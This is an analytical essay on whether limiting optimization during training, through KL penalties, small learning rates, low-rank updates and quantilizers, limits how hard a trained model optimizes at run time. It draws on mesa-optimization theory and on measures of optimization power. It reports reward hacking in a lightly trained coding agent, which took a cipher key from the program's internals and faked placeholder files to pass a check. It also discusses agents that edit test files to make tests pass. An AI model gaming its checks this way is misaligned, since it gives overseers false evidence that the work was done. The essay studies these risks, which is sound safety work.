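# Whether Limiting Optimization in Training Limits How Hard the Trained Model Optimizes

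## Limits on training and optimizers produced by training

Developers train a machine-learning model with an optimization algorithm that adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, many thousands of times, each time in whatever direction improves a score. The weights stay fixed after training, but some models still optimize when people use them. A coding agent, for example, drafts a repair, runs it, reads the error and tries something else. A training limit is any cap on the optimization that developers apply during training. Run-time optimization is the selecting or steering towards an objective that the finished model does in use. There are reasons to doubt that a training limit also keeps run-time optimization gentle, though this would be convenient because developers control training directly.

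### Proxies and the machinery of training

Optimization needs a score, and the score is usually a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. A developer who wants working software, for example, counts passing tests. The proxy and the goal can diverge under hard optimization. Goodhart's law, named after a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made about monetary policy in 1975, is the observation that a measure loses its value as a measure once people make it a target. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out how this happens when the score comes from automated checks. The reward depends only on how often the checks accept an answer, not on how many accepted answers are wrong. Suppose the tests accept 50% of a model's programs and a tenth of those are wrong, so that 45% of all its programs work. Training then raises acceptance to 80%, but half of the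 accepted programs are now wrong. Reward has risen by 30 points, while the share of programs that work has fallen to 40%. Moya and colleagues saw reward rise and correctness fall in a real language model, and they proved that a monitor with only the training record and the checks' verdicts cannot detect the errors.

The usual training algorithm is gradient descent. It computes how a small change in each weight would alter the loss (a measure of error), then moves all the weights a short way in the direction that lowers it. The update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the weights, L is the loss and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Language models get most of their ability from pretraining, in which gradient descent teaches the network to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. They are then fine-tuned on much smaller datasets. *GLM-5* (2026),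 a paper on the Chinese open-weight model of that name, describes a typical sequence of supervised fine-tuning on example responses, followed by reinforcement learning for reasoning, agent tasks and general helpfulness.

In reinforcement learning, the model acts as a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output in each situation. The model samples several outputs, a reward function scores them, and gradient steps make the high-scoring ones more likely. When the reward is based on human feedback, the score comes from a second network trained to predict which outputs people prefer. A "verifiable" reward comes from an automatic check instead. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) gives the usual examples: answer checkers, rule-based evaluators and executable tests.

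### Measuring distance from a reference policy

To limit how far reinforcement learning moves a model, a developer needs a fixed point to measure from. That point is the reference policy, often a frozen copy of the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. The standard measure is the KL divergence (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler), which for a prompt x and outputs y is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

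The KL divergence of the trained policy π from the reference is the average, over outputs sampled from π, of the logarithm of π's probability for the output divided by the reference's. It is in nats if the logarithm is natural and in bits if it is base 2.

If the reference policy's program passes the tests with probability 0.1 and fails with probability 0.9, and training brings both probabilities to 0.5, the KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference policy is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or about 0.80 − 0.29 = 0.51 nats (0.74 bits). For a policy that always passes, the divergence is ln(1/0.1), or about 2.3 nats. If the reference policy gives an outcome probability zero, any policy that ever produces that outcome has infinite divergence.

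The sum does not depend on which outcome is good. It would be the same 0.51 nats for an agent whose probability of deleting the test files rose from 0.1 to 0.5. Moya and colleagues make the related point that penalties of this sort cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors without a loss of correct answers, because they use only the policy and the checker.

A KL budget, the largest divergence that training allows, means little unless it is specified per token, per update or per episode (one complete run of a task). *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) explains that the divergence over a whole output is the sum of the contributions from each token. An agent's episode can take tens of thousands of tokens, and even an average of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 50 nats over 50,000 tokens.

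### The limits developers use, and the one they often drop

The best-known training limit is a KL penalty. The developer maximises expected reward minus β times the divergence from the reference policy. In *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on training language models, Lambert derives the policy that is best under this objective. It multiplies the reference policy's probability for each output by exp(reward/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. In the example above, going from a 10% pass rate to certainty gains 0.9 in reward and adds a penalty of 2.3β. At β = 0.5 that penalty is 1.15, which exceeds the gain, and the best policy has a pass rate of about 45%. At β = 0.05, which Lambert gives as the fixed setting in one open training library, the penalty is only 0.12 and the best policy passes practically every time. A KL penalty with a small β therefore limits optimization very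 little if training runs long enough.

A divergence budget is stricter than a fixed penalty. In 2019, the first team to fine-tune language models on human preferences set a target divergence and used a controller that raised the penalty weight β when the policy exceeded the target and lowered it when the policy fell below. Some current methods set a target for each update instead. *ReNCE* (2026) uses a target divergence of 0.01 between the policies before and after an update. This keeps each step small but doesn't limit the total divergence, since several hundred small steps in one direction can take the policy far from where it started.

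Other limits restrict changes to the weights without regard to the model's outputs. A developer can stop training after a few gradient steps or choose a low learning rate. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained open models to carry out programming tasks through a computer's command line, with a learning rate of one millionth and 500 steps. They scored a saved copy of the model every 100 steps and reported the best. Early stopping of this kind is hardly a safety measure, because choosing the stopping point by benchmark score adds a little more selection on a proxy.

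Low-rank updates restrict how training can change the weights. The developer freezes each large weight matrix and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, an update of rank 32 has about 262,000 adjustable numbers, 1.6% of the full matrix's 16.8 million. The common version, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), is popular because it saves memory. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) puts the memory for full fine-tuning of even a seven-billion-parameter model at over 100 gigabytes. LoRA looks like a weak limit on behaviour. The review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) cites work in which LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning even at minimal rank, perhaps because such training needs to store little new information in the weights.

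Small steps, short runs and low-rank updates are ordinary engineering choices in 2026. The KL penalty is used less consistently. It remains standard when rewards are learned from human feedback because, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that periodically replacing the reference policy with a newer one worked better than a fixed or shrinking penalty. After each replacement, the penalty measures distance from the new reference policy instead of the original one.

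Developers often leave out the KL penalty when training with verifiable rewards. The Allen Institute for AI's team removed it for *Olmo 3* (2025), calling this common practice, and reported no over-optimization or instability as a result. The GLM-5 team removed it from its reasoning stage to speed up improvement. According to Lambert, the recipes for Moonshot's Kimi models, from K2 to K3, have no KL penalty and no reference policy. Lambert also reports that Ivison and colleagues tried a small penalty and found that it made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward. Their final penalty coefficient, β, was zero. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the objective makes no reference to the starting model when β is zero.

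However, the Mila researchers found that a KL penalty can stabilise training when the data come from an out-of-date copy of the policy. In one set of experiments in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), a standard method collapsed without the penalty, but that penalty kept the policy close to the copy that had generated the latest data, not to a trusted original. Lambert sees the same shift across the field, with developers of tool-using agents still limiting drift from the policy that produced the samples, to keep training numerically stable. None of these constraints caps the total distance from the starting model. That distance may still be small, since Lambert also reports evidence that reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends towards solutions close to the starting model. But someone would have to measure that closeness, because no developer has imposed it.

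Lambert attributes the decline of the penalty to verifiable rewards being much less prone to over-optimization than learned ones. That advantage depends on how good the checks are. When Ivison and colleagues had a language model audit the 14,601 programming tasks they had generated, it flagged 76.4% as having checks too weak to enforce a correct solution and rated only 7.7% free of problems. They repaired or discarded the faulty tasks before the final training run.

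### A coding agent that wants watching

Suppose a developer lightly fine-tunes a capable general model, with a reward of 1 when its code passes the tests and 0 when it does not. Nearly all of the agent's skill comes from earlier training. In use, it reads the code, writes a plan, runs commands, looks at the results and revises. It can make the tests pass by fixing the bug, by writing code that recognises the tested inputs and returns the expected answers, or by editing the test file. Does light fine-tuning mean the agent will search only lightly for ways to make the tests pass, or might it plan its way to a pass by any route that works?

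The nine-billion-parameter agent that Ivison and colleagues trained is a fair example of light training, at least by learning rate and number of steps. They lightly checked its benchmark runs and found two clear cases of cheating. In one, the agent was supposed to recover a cipher key by cryptanalysis but imported the key from the program's internals. In its written reasoning, it called this cheating that needed fixing, then noted that the instructions did not forbid it and submitted the result. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was supposed to process, made placeholder files with the same names and filled in the summary table by hand, reasoning that the evaluation "likely checks the final state". Both attempts scored zero. These cases show a lightly trained agent reasoning about the evaluation as something separate from the task, but two cases from a light check are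 thin evidence, and without the same check on the model before training they cannot show whether training caused the behaviour.

A developer would like such an agent to optimize mildly, pursuing a goal well enough and then stopping, without pushing the measure of that goal to an extreme. A mild coding agent, for example, fixes the bug, runs the tests and stops. *Mild optimization*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment from the 2010s, gives the standard illustration, in which someone asks a very capable AI to paint one car pink. A mild AI paints the car and stops. Giving the AI a goal it can fully achieve does not ensure this behavior. If the goal is that at least one car be pink, a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success still beats a plan with a 0.999 chance, so the AI has a reason to go to absurd lengths for the difference. Accepting any plan with a chance above 0.95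 does not help much either, because the absurd plans also meet that threshold.

### Where the question came from

The Arbital entry concerns how an agent chooses its actions. One proposal it discusses is the quantilizer, which samples from the top fraction of a trusted distribution of actions instead of taking the single best one. The entry also warns that an apparently mild system might contain or create "daemons", optimizers that arise inside it or in its environment as a side effect of what it does. It proposes that the optimizing power of any daemon should count against the system's limit, so a design that is mild only when its daemons are left out of the count would fail. The entry describes the problem as hard to exhibit in the machine learning of its day and predicts that progress will come from theory.

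That rule is hard to satisfy in training, because neither a KL penalty nor a step count measures the search that the trained network performs when it runs. A KL penalty measures how far the output probabilities have moved, and a step count measures how long the training algorithm ran.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the terms now used for this problem, partly to replace "daemon", which they thought misleading and too anthropomorphic. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap is not an optimizer, though the person who designed it to keep water in was. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights, and they call it the base optimizer.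 If the network it produces also searches for ways to meet an objective of its own, they call that network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta"). Whether a network is a mesa-optimizer depends on how it works internally, so two agents with identical test scores could differ, with one planning its actions and the other relying on many learned habits.

Hubinger and colleagues warned in 2019 that safety properties of the base optimizer may not transfer to the mesa-optimizer. The mesa-optimizer might pursue an objective other than the one its developers trained it on, or it might optimize strongly where nobody intended any run-time optimization and take extreme actions as a result. The second hazard is the more direct worry for training limits, because it arises even when the objective matches the reward exactly. A coding agent that wants precisely what its training rewarded,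 passing tests, is already aiming at a proxy. The case was then theoretical, and they wrote that the systems of the time certainly did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

### The argument in five premises

Together, these premises form an argument that a developer cannot infer mild behaviour at run time from light training. The first two are true almost by definition. The last three are factual claims, though the third premise is only that something can happen, which leaves open how often it does.

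1. A training limit caps a change from a starting point. A KL budget caps how far the output probabilities move from the reference policy, while a short run at a low learning rate restricts how far the weights travel. If the starting model already searches hard for high-scoring actions, a cap on change leaves that search in place.

2. Run-time strength is a different quantity. It concerns how thoroughly the model in use sorts through possible actions for those that serve an objective. An agent that tries a thousand patches and keeps the best is optimizing harder than one that submits its first attempt, however much or little training produced either of them. The two quantities may still constrain each other, most plausibly when the KL budget covers whole episodes and so applies to everything the agent does.

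3. A small change can yield or release a strong run-time optimizer. Pretraining may already have given the network the parts of a planner. Fine-tuning would then only have to make the network use them more often, or point them at the tests.

4. Trained networks do plan. The argument needs real models that represent future steps or compare alternatives before they act, in their internal computation or in their written reasoning. If they only reproduce good habits, there is no run-time search for the training limit to miss.

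5. Such planning pushes proxies to extremes. An agent that compares many routes to a passing test will sooner or later come across routes where the tests pass and the software does not work, and if it ranks routes by the tests alone it has no reason to prefer the honest ones.

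## What counts as strong optimization at run time

In Premise 2, the strength of run-time optimization is a separate quantity from the change that training makes. KL divergence measures that change, but strength needs its own measure. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, made the best-known proposal, which is to measure how small a target the optimizer hits.

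### Optimization power in bits

The recipe needs a ranking of the possible outcomes and a baseline, P₀, which gives the probability of each outcome when nothing is optimizing. Take the outcome x that the optimizer reached, find the baseline probability of doing at least that well, and convert it to bits:

$$\mathrm{OP}(x) = -\log_2 P_0(\text{an outcome at least as good as } x).$$

If the list of outcomes is finite and there is no reason to favour any of them, P₀ is a fraction of the list. Suppose a coding agent could submit any of 1,024 patches and submits the one that passes the most tests. Only one patch in 1,024 does that well, so the agent has exerted log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of optimization. The fourth-best patch would score 8 bits, because four patches do at least that well and each additional bit halves that number.

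With blind trial and error, each additional bit on this scale roughly doubles the number of attempts needed. An agent that drafts a thousand patches at random and keeps the best will usually land near the top thousandth, which is about 10 bits. Reaching 20 bits the same way takes about a million drafts.

A single outcome can also score high by luck. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of such measures, therefore scores an action by the average over the outcomes it might lead to. The alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy compares whole policies. Draw a policy π′ at random from a baseline collection ξ, and ask how likely it is to do at least as well on average as the policy π under study:

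$$g(\pi) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi'\sim\xi}\big[\,\mathbb{E}\,U(\pi') \ge \mathbb{E}\,U(\pi)\,\big].$$

Here U is a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes, and the averages are taken over the environments a policy might meet. If only one random policy in 1,024 does as well as π, then π scores 10 bits. An agent that types gibberish and happens to fix one bug scores very high on Yudkowsky's count for that bug but close to zero on Kosoy's, because over many bugs its gibberish does no better than any other. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), which presents a mathematical theory of agents that treat themselves as part of the physical world, uses a version of this definition that also scores a policy relative to a "baseline policy mixture".

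Yudkowsky's measure uses only the order of the outcomes. The second-best outcome of three gets the same score whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The 2023 review tried to fix this by asking what fraction of the baseline's expected utility, counted upwards from the worst possible outcome, comes from outcomes at least as good as the one reached. But adding an imaginary, terrible outcome with zero probability pushes the measured optimization towards zero, because nearly all the utility then comes from avoiding that outcome. When outcomes are ranked by a proxy such as tests passed, a score of 10 bits shows how far the result is into the tail of the proxy, but not whether it is an excellent repair or a rewritten test file.

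The score also leaves out effort. A commenter on the review imagined two buttons, one of which produces the best possible world and the other a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, but the scores differ enormously. Conversely, a patch that an agent recalls from memory scores the same as an equally good one that it finds on the thousandth attempt. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay proposed using separate words for power, which shows in the result, and effort, which depends on the number of trials and the resources each one uses.

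### The score depends on the baseline

Yudkowsky himself pointed out that people rarely measure optimization against random noise. They assume a base level of intelligence and count only what would take a human some work, so a solution that a chimpanzee could not find looks obvious to them.

The choice of baseline can greatly change the number of bits. Suppose a bug needs one particular change of 15 characters. Random typing on a 100-character keyboard has a one in 10³⁰ chance of producing it, so the fix is worth about 100 bits against that baseline. Against the earlier reference policy, which passes the tests one time in ten, the same fix is worth log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

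A model identical to the reference policy has zero KL divergence from it. But it passes one time in ten, scoring 100 bits against random typing when it passes and zero otherwise, so it averages 10 bits. Fine-tuning it to pass every time adds 3.3 bits of KL divergence (the 2.3 nats of the earlier example) and raises its average score by 90 bits, to 100. The two scales are easy to confuse because both use bits. A pretrained model is already a very strong starting point, and a KL budget limits only how far training moves the model from there.

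Yudkowsky makes a similar point about Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. Its programmers only had to build it once, but the machine had to optimize afresh in each game. A developer who limits fine-tuning limits an addition to the one-time work of building the model, which is separate from the work the model does on each new task.

One commenter on the 2023 review argued that the entire problem is choosing the right baseline. Tacos are harder to get in a desert than in Berkeley, so the same person seems to exert more optimization power by getting one in the desert. Another commenter worried that an observer who fully understands an algorithm is never surprised by its output, so nothing would count as an optimizer to someone who knew enough. A fair answer is that the baseline describes what would happen if no optimizer were present, so knowing that one is present doesn't change it.

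Research on training limits has less need for one correct baseline, because different baselines suit different questions. Random typing is a reasonable baseline for measuring how capable a model is. A trusted policy is a better baseline for judging whether the model will make a proxy unreliable. Tests, for example, are a decent measure of software when programmers write patches in the ordinary way, so a developer should worry about how far the agent's patches depart from those.

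All of this assumes a known objective, but a trained network's objective isn't given. Every system perfectly maximises the objective of behaving exactly as it does, so asking which objective a system maximises doesn't help. Hubinger and colleagues make this point about the bottle cap. Kosoy later proposed, in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), finding the objective and prior beliefs that make a policy seem most successful, then subtracting a penalty for how complicated that interpretation is. The objective of behaving exactly as the policy does has to contain a description of the whole policy, so the penalty cancels its success. Much about this measure is still conjecture. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) gives a more practical alternative, with algorithms that compute how goal-directed a policy is towards a known utility function, a family of candidate functions or a set of variables,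 though its experiments are small.

### Search, control and learned habit

Bits measure an optimizer's results. Several researchers have tried to classify optimizers by how they get those results, though their categories differ.

Abram Demski, an alignment researcher, argued in 2019 that people were using "optimizer" for two different things, selection and control. A selection process tries many options, gets a score for each and outputs one. Bad options only waste time. A control process gets a single run, and each action affects the result. Demski's standard example is a heat-seeking missile, which reads its sensors, adjusts its course and cannot undo a turn. Optimization is easier to measure in bits for a selection process because its options can be counted. The missile flies only one path, so measuring its optimization requires someone to decide what it would otherwise have done.

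Selection and control can also contain each other. A planner that steers a robot is a controller with a selection process inside it, and a good search algorithm needs something like control to decide which option to examine next. A coding agent might draft ten patches in a scratch copy and discard nine, which is selection, and then push a change to a live server, which is control. Demski wondered whether selection and control are two kinds of system or two ways of analysing the same one.

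Beren Millidge, a machine-learning researcher, distinguishes two kinds of optimization by when the computation happens. In direct optimization, the system computes an answer for the current situation, as a chess program does when it builds a tree of possible moves from the current position. In amortised optimization, a network learns a mapping from situations to good answers during training and applies it afterwards. The term comes from accounting, where amortising a cost means spreading it over time. Training takes a lot of computation, but each later use takes little. A chess program that searches needs only the rules and a lot of computing power, while one that relies on a learned mapping needs data from millions of games.

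Millidge argued that this matters for safety because a direct optimizer, given enough computing time, can behave in ways arbitrarily far from anything it did before. An amortised optimizer can go only as far as its learned mapping generalises, and is likely to stay near its training examples. Real systems mix the two. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, searches through moves but uses learned networks to choose which moves to focus on. Millidge thought that the fixed number of layers in current networks made it hard for a powerful search to develop inside a single pass, but also described written step-by-step reasoning as a basic form of direct optimization. An agent's episode can now take tens of thousands of tokens, which leaves a lot of room for such reasoning.

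People also disagree about whether to look inside the system. Alex Flint's 2020 account defines an optimizing system by its behaviour. Such a system tends to move from a wide range of starting states into a small set of target states, and it gets back on course after a disturbance. The 2019 definition from Hubinger and colleagues depends only on structure, specifically whether the system runs an internal search. A commenter on Demski's essay argued that a system can search internally without being an optimizing system in Flint's sense, because the search takes place inside a model of the world. If the model is wrong, the search can find what it was looking for in the model without steering anything in the world.

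### Five hard cases

The definitions agree about ordinary planners and come apart on stranger objects.

| Case | Selection or control | Direct or amortised | Steers robustly to a target | Searches internally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | Neither | Neither | No | No |
| Heat-seeking missile | Control | Closer to amortised | Yes | No |
| Lookup table for perfect chess | Control | Amortised | Yes, within chess | No |
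| Planner with a false model of the world | Selection | Direct | Not reliably | Yes |
| Language model comparing written plans | Both | Both | Often | Yes |

The bottle cap shows that bits alone are not enough to identify strong optimization. Water staying in the bottle scores many bits because it is very improbable against a baseline in which water can run anywhere, but the cap does nothing to bring spilled water back.

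A heat-seeking missile corrects its course, so it can reach its target from many launch positions and in changing winds without comparing plans. It follows heat as a proxy for the target, and a pilot can exploit this by dropping a hot flare. So a system without search can chase a proxy to the wrong place, though in this case someone else has to supply the flare.

A lookup table for perfect chess would list a best move for every legal position. No such table exists, but it is a useful test case because its results would be so extreme. Suppose that only one move in thirty is good enough at each of 40 turns. Random play would match the table with a chance of one in 30⁴⁰, so the table's game would count as about 196 bits of optimization. Yet the table would not compare any moves during the game. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay raised the same puzzle about checkers, suggesting that playing it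 might no longer require optimization because a program that provably plays correctly already existed. Another replied that having a solution does not mean that finding it took no optimization. That seems right, and it implies that the optimization would happen before the game, when the table is made.

*Goals and short descriptions*, an essay on what makes a system goal-directed, notes that most lookup tables are incompressible, meaning that no description of them is much shorter than the table itself. The perfect chess table, however, has a very short description, which is the rules plus an instruction to search for a win. The pattern of its answers reveals its goal, even though it runs no search. If the rules change slightly, the table still gives the old moves, while a search program that receives the new rules will look for a win under them.

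A planner with a false model can optimize strongly without achieving its goal. Suppose a coding agent is wrong about which function the tests call. It compares 1,024 plans and picks the best one, which is 10 bits of optimization relative to its own model of the program, but the function it rewrites has no effect on the test results. This failure provides little safety, because the same search becomes effective as soon as the agent corrects its mistake, perhaps after reading one error message.

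The language model that writes out its plans is the case closest to current practice. It produces each token with a learned mapping, which is amortised. But over many tokens it may list several fixes, estimate which will pass the tests and choose one, and that sequence is a search for an answer to this particular problem. The weights need to contain only the procedure for listing and comparing, not the final plan. Because training produced that procedure, this counts as internal search here, provided that the written comparison drives the choice.

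### Search that developers add from outside

Some systems are optimizers because their designers built search into them. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of TreeQN, a game-playing network designed to run a tree search over predicted future states. They point out that a plain network with enough capacity might learn a similar algorithm without anyone having planned it, and only a network that learned its search this way would be a mesa-optimizer.

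With language models, the added search often runs outside the network. A developer can sample 1,024 patches from a reference model and have a short script submit whichever passes the most tests. This selection applies roughly 10 bits of optimization relative to the model's ordinary output. It changes no weights, so a limit on training doesn't apply to it. The complete system can optimize the proxy, here the number of tests passed, as hard as a model that learned to do the same search by itself, so a risk assessment should cover the complete system.

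Added search is nevertheless easier to manage than learned search, because a developer can read the number 1,024 in the script and reduce it. No line of code sets the size of a learned search, and the developer may not know that the search exists, how many options it considers or what it ranks them by.

### Which notion matters for a proxy

Hubinger and colleagues defined optimizers by search because of how a model that searches behaves after training, when its output no longer depends on the reward that shaped it. Its output depends instead on the objective it uses in the search, and it will keep aiming at that objective when its surroundings change. In their example, an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. In a new maze with blue doors, it might navigate just as skilfully to some other red object. An agent that relies on a bundle of habits seems more likely to navigate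 badly in an unfamiliar maze, which is a less dangerous way to fail. The paper's worry about "extremal actions" is about models that stay competent in new conditions.

They concede in a footnote that search might be neither necessary nor sufficient for coherent pursuit of an objective. One co-author later expressed fairly low confidence in the argument, and said that a purely behavioural distinction would be better because behaviour causes the harm, but that they had not managed to find one.

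Demski replied that controllers without search can be powerful too, and plants are an example from nature. A rocket's guidance system can contain a model of the world and an explicit target, and for a simple enough task its best policy is a formula that requires no search. A safeguard based on detecting computing effort spent comparing options would also miss a learned controller like this. The co-author answered that harder tasks seem to need search. For example, a rocket that must choose its own target and evade countermeasures is difficult to reduce to a formula. Neither side had proof, and although they discussed AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, which played complex video games well with no search built in, they could not say whether the networks had learned to search.

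For the narrower question of whether an agent pushes a proxy to an extreme, the result matters more than the process that produced it. A lookup table with an entry for editing the test file does the same harm as a planner that comes up with the edit on its own. The useful measure is therefore how high the agent's behaviour scores on the proxy, in bits relative to a trusted policy, over a whole episode and on the tasks it actually encounters.

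Internal search matters because it helps to predict that number. A table contains a bad entry only if something put it there beforehand, so a limit on fine-tuning can at least restrict which new entries fine-tuning adds. A planner can come up with the edit at run time, in a program unlike any in its training, and more time to think gives it more chances to do so. Demski's controllers are a reason not to assume that a system without search is mild, but a system that searches is still likely to get further in unfamiliar situations than one that doesn't.

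Premise 2 is clearly true when the baseline is random action, but less clearly so when the baseline is the reference policy. In the 15-character example, the model that always passes has 3.3 bits more optimization power than the reference policy, and its KL divergence from that policy is also 3.3 bits. How reassuring this is depends on the reference policy, because if that policy already edits the test file one time in ten, a model that edits it every time is also only 3.3 bits away.

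## What a divergence limit guarantees whatever the network does inside

KL divergence from the reference policy depends only on output probabilities, so a planner and a lookup table that give every output the same probability have the same divergence. A KL limit therefore applies equally to a model that searches and one that doesn't search, and a developer doesn't have to know which of them training produced. This is the best argument that a training limit can also limit run-time optimization. The argument is a theorem, but it is reassuring only when the KL limit is smaller than one might expect.

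### From a KL budget to the chance of a disaster

Pick any event that an episode either contains or doesn't, such as the agent deleting a customer's database. Call its probability p under the reference policy and r under the trained policy. The data-processing inequality is a standard result: putting two distributions through the same procedure never increases the KL divergence between them. Let the procedure read a finished episode and answer yes if the database is gone and no otherwise. The two policies' answers can't diverge by more than their full episodes do, so with a budget of K nats

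$$r\ln\frac{r}{p} + (1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-p} \le K.$$

*Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses this inequality to work out how much divergence a model needs to reach a given rate of correct answers. *ThinkSafe* (2026) derives it by splitting the total divergence into three parts: one for how often the event happens, one for how the policies differ within episodes that contain it, and one for how they differ within episodes that don't. The last two can't be negative, so the first can't exceed the total. A policy reaches the limit exactly when it changes only how often the event happens and otherwise copies the reference.

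The bound also applies to events outside the model. Both policies act in the same environment, so the environment's probabilities cancel in the ratio, and only the agent's own choices add to the divergence. The bound on an act still holds if the model writes 10,000 tokens of plans first.

Suppose the reference policy deletes the database with probability p, once in a billion episodes. A KL budget of 1 nat lets the trained policy do it in about 6% of episodes, a budget of 10 nats in about 52%, and a budget of 20 nats in about 97%. Doing it in every episode requires ln(1/p), or 20.7 nats. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, write that a KL constraint keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if they are unlikely under the reference policy. That is true only when the budget is far below ln(1/p).

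A slightly looser version of the bound is that r is at most (K + 0.69)/ln(1/p). It depends on p only through the logarithm, so making the event much rarer lowers the bound only a little. If the reference policy deleted the database once in a trillion episodes, a thousand times less often, a budget of 10 nats would still allow the trained policy to delete it in about 39% of episodes. To keep the one-in-a-billion event below one in a thousand, the developer needs a budget of about 0.013 nats for the whole episode.

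A developer can also use the inequality in reverse, to learn about the reference policy. A simpler form of it in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* (2026) implies that if the divergence is no larger than r, then p is at least r/e², or about 14% of r. If an agent edits its tests in 10% of episodes after training that moved it by at most 0.1 nats, the reference policy must already have edited them in at least about 1.4% of episodes.

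Similar reasoning limits run-time optimization as a whole, measured against the reference policy. On Yudkowsky's scale, with natural logarithms, the reference policy scores s nats or more with probability at most e⁻ˢ. *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation* relies on a general inequality, which holds for any function g of the outcome: the trained policy's average of g is at most K plus the logarithm of the reference policy's average of eᵍ. Let m be the trained policy's average score, and take g to be (1 − 1/m) times the score. The result is

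$$m - \ln m \le K + 1.$$

A budget of 10 nats therefore caps the average score at 13.6 nats, or about 20 bits, and a budget of 1 nat caps it at about 4.5 bits. The cap applies to any fixed ranking of outcomes, including an unidentified objective that the network learned in training. So the two quantities in Premise 2 constrain each other when the reference policy is the baseline and the budget covers the whole episode.

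Limits on other measures of distance can guarantee less. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any one event. A limit of 0.1 would let an event go from impossible to 10% likely, whereas any finite KL limit keeps an impossible event impossible. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, the only actions that gain probability are those optimal for the reward, which is what a developer fears when the reward is a poor proxy. The protection that a KL limit gives against impossible events is mostly theoretical, however, because a language model ordinarily gives every sequence of tokens a nonzero probability.

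### Why a cap on the largest ratio protects more

The policy that deletes the database in 52% of episodes has made deletion about 500 million times more likely while staying within a limit of 10 nats. KL divergence is an average over episodes, so a limit on it allows a policy to put nearly the whole change into one rare event. Here the log-ratio is about 20 in the episodes with a deletion and slightly below zero in the rest, which averages to 10.

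A quantilizer can't do this. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the formal definition. A quantilizer ranks the reference policy's actions by the proxy and finds the threshold that separates the top fraction q. Every action above the threshold gets its reference probability divided by q, and every action below it gets zero. An action that straddles the threshold gets whatever probability is left. If no action straddles it, every action the quantilizer can take is exactly 1/q times as likely as under the reference policy. The log-ratio is then always ln(1/q), so the KL divergence is also ln(1/q), and no event becomes more than 1/q times as likely.

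At 10 nats, q is e⁻¹⁰, or about one in 22,000. The probability of the one-in-a-billion deletion then stays at about 2 in 100,000, whereas a KL limit of 10 nats allows it to reach 52%.

| Divergence for the whole episode | Most that a KL budget allows | Most that a quantilizer with the same divergence allows |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 0.08% | 1.01 in a billion |
| 1 nat | 6% | 2.7 in a billion |
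| 10 nats | 52% | 2 in 100,000 |
| 20 nats | 97% | 49% |

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers in 2015 and proved a bound on their cost. Let c be any cost that is never negative. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[c].$$

The proof takes one step. No action's probability grows by more than a factor of 1/q, so its contribution to the average cost doesn't either. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the examples of a 0.1-quantilizer, whose average cost is at most 10 times that of its reference distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer, whose average cost is at most 100 times. The guarantee holds even if nobody knows the cost function. Taylor also proved that no other policy with the same guarantee gets a higher expected score on the proxy.

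At 10 nats the multiplier is about 22,000, so if the reference policy does one cent of damage in an average episode, a quantilizer could do about $220. The guarantee also assumes that whatever the proxy leaves out can do only limited good, though it may do great harm. Otherwise the reference policy might look harmless on average because rare large benefits offset rare large harms, and selecting by the proxy could keep the harms and lose the benefits. Carey shows that in that case plain imitation of the reference policy still has a guarantee, but a quantilizer has none. In Carey's small experiments, on two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game, quantilizers did better than agents trained to maximise the proxy. They clearly beat plain imitation on just one of the control tasks and not on the pinball game, the only task where the theorem applied.

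The script from the previous section that samples many patches and submits the best one has a similar safeguard. It can pick an output only if the model draws it, so picking the best of n samples makes no output more than n times as likely. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) took n up to 60,000, which gives a KL divergence of about 10 nats by their formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n. With n = 60,000, an output with a one-in-a-billion chance of being drawn in a single sample has at most a 6 in 100,000 chance of being picked. Reinforcement learning has no such limit at the same divergence. Gao and colleagues also found that it needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to optimize the proxy to a similar degree, and they concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare amounts of optimization between methods.

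### What a KL penalty aims for

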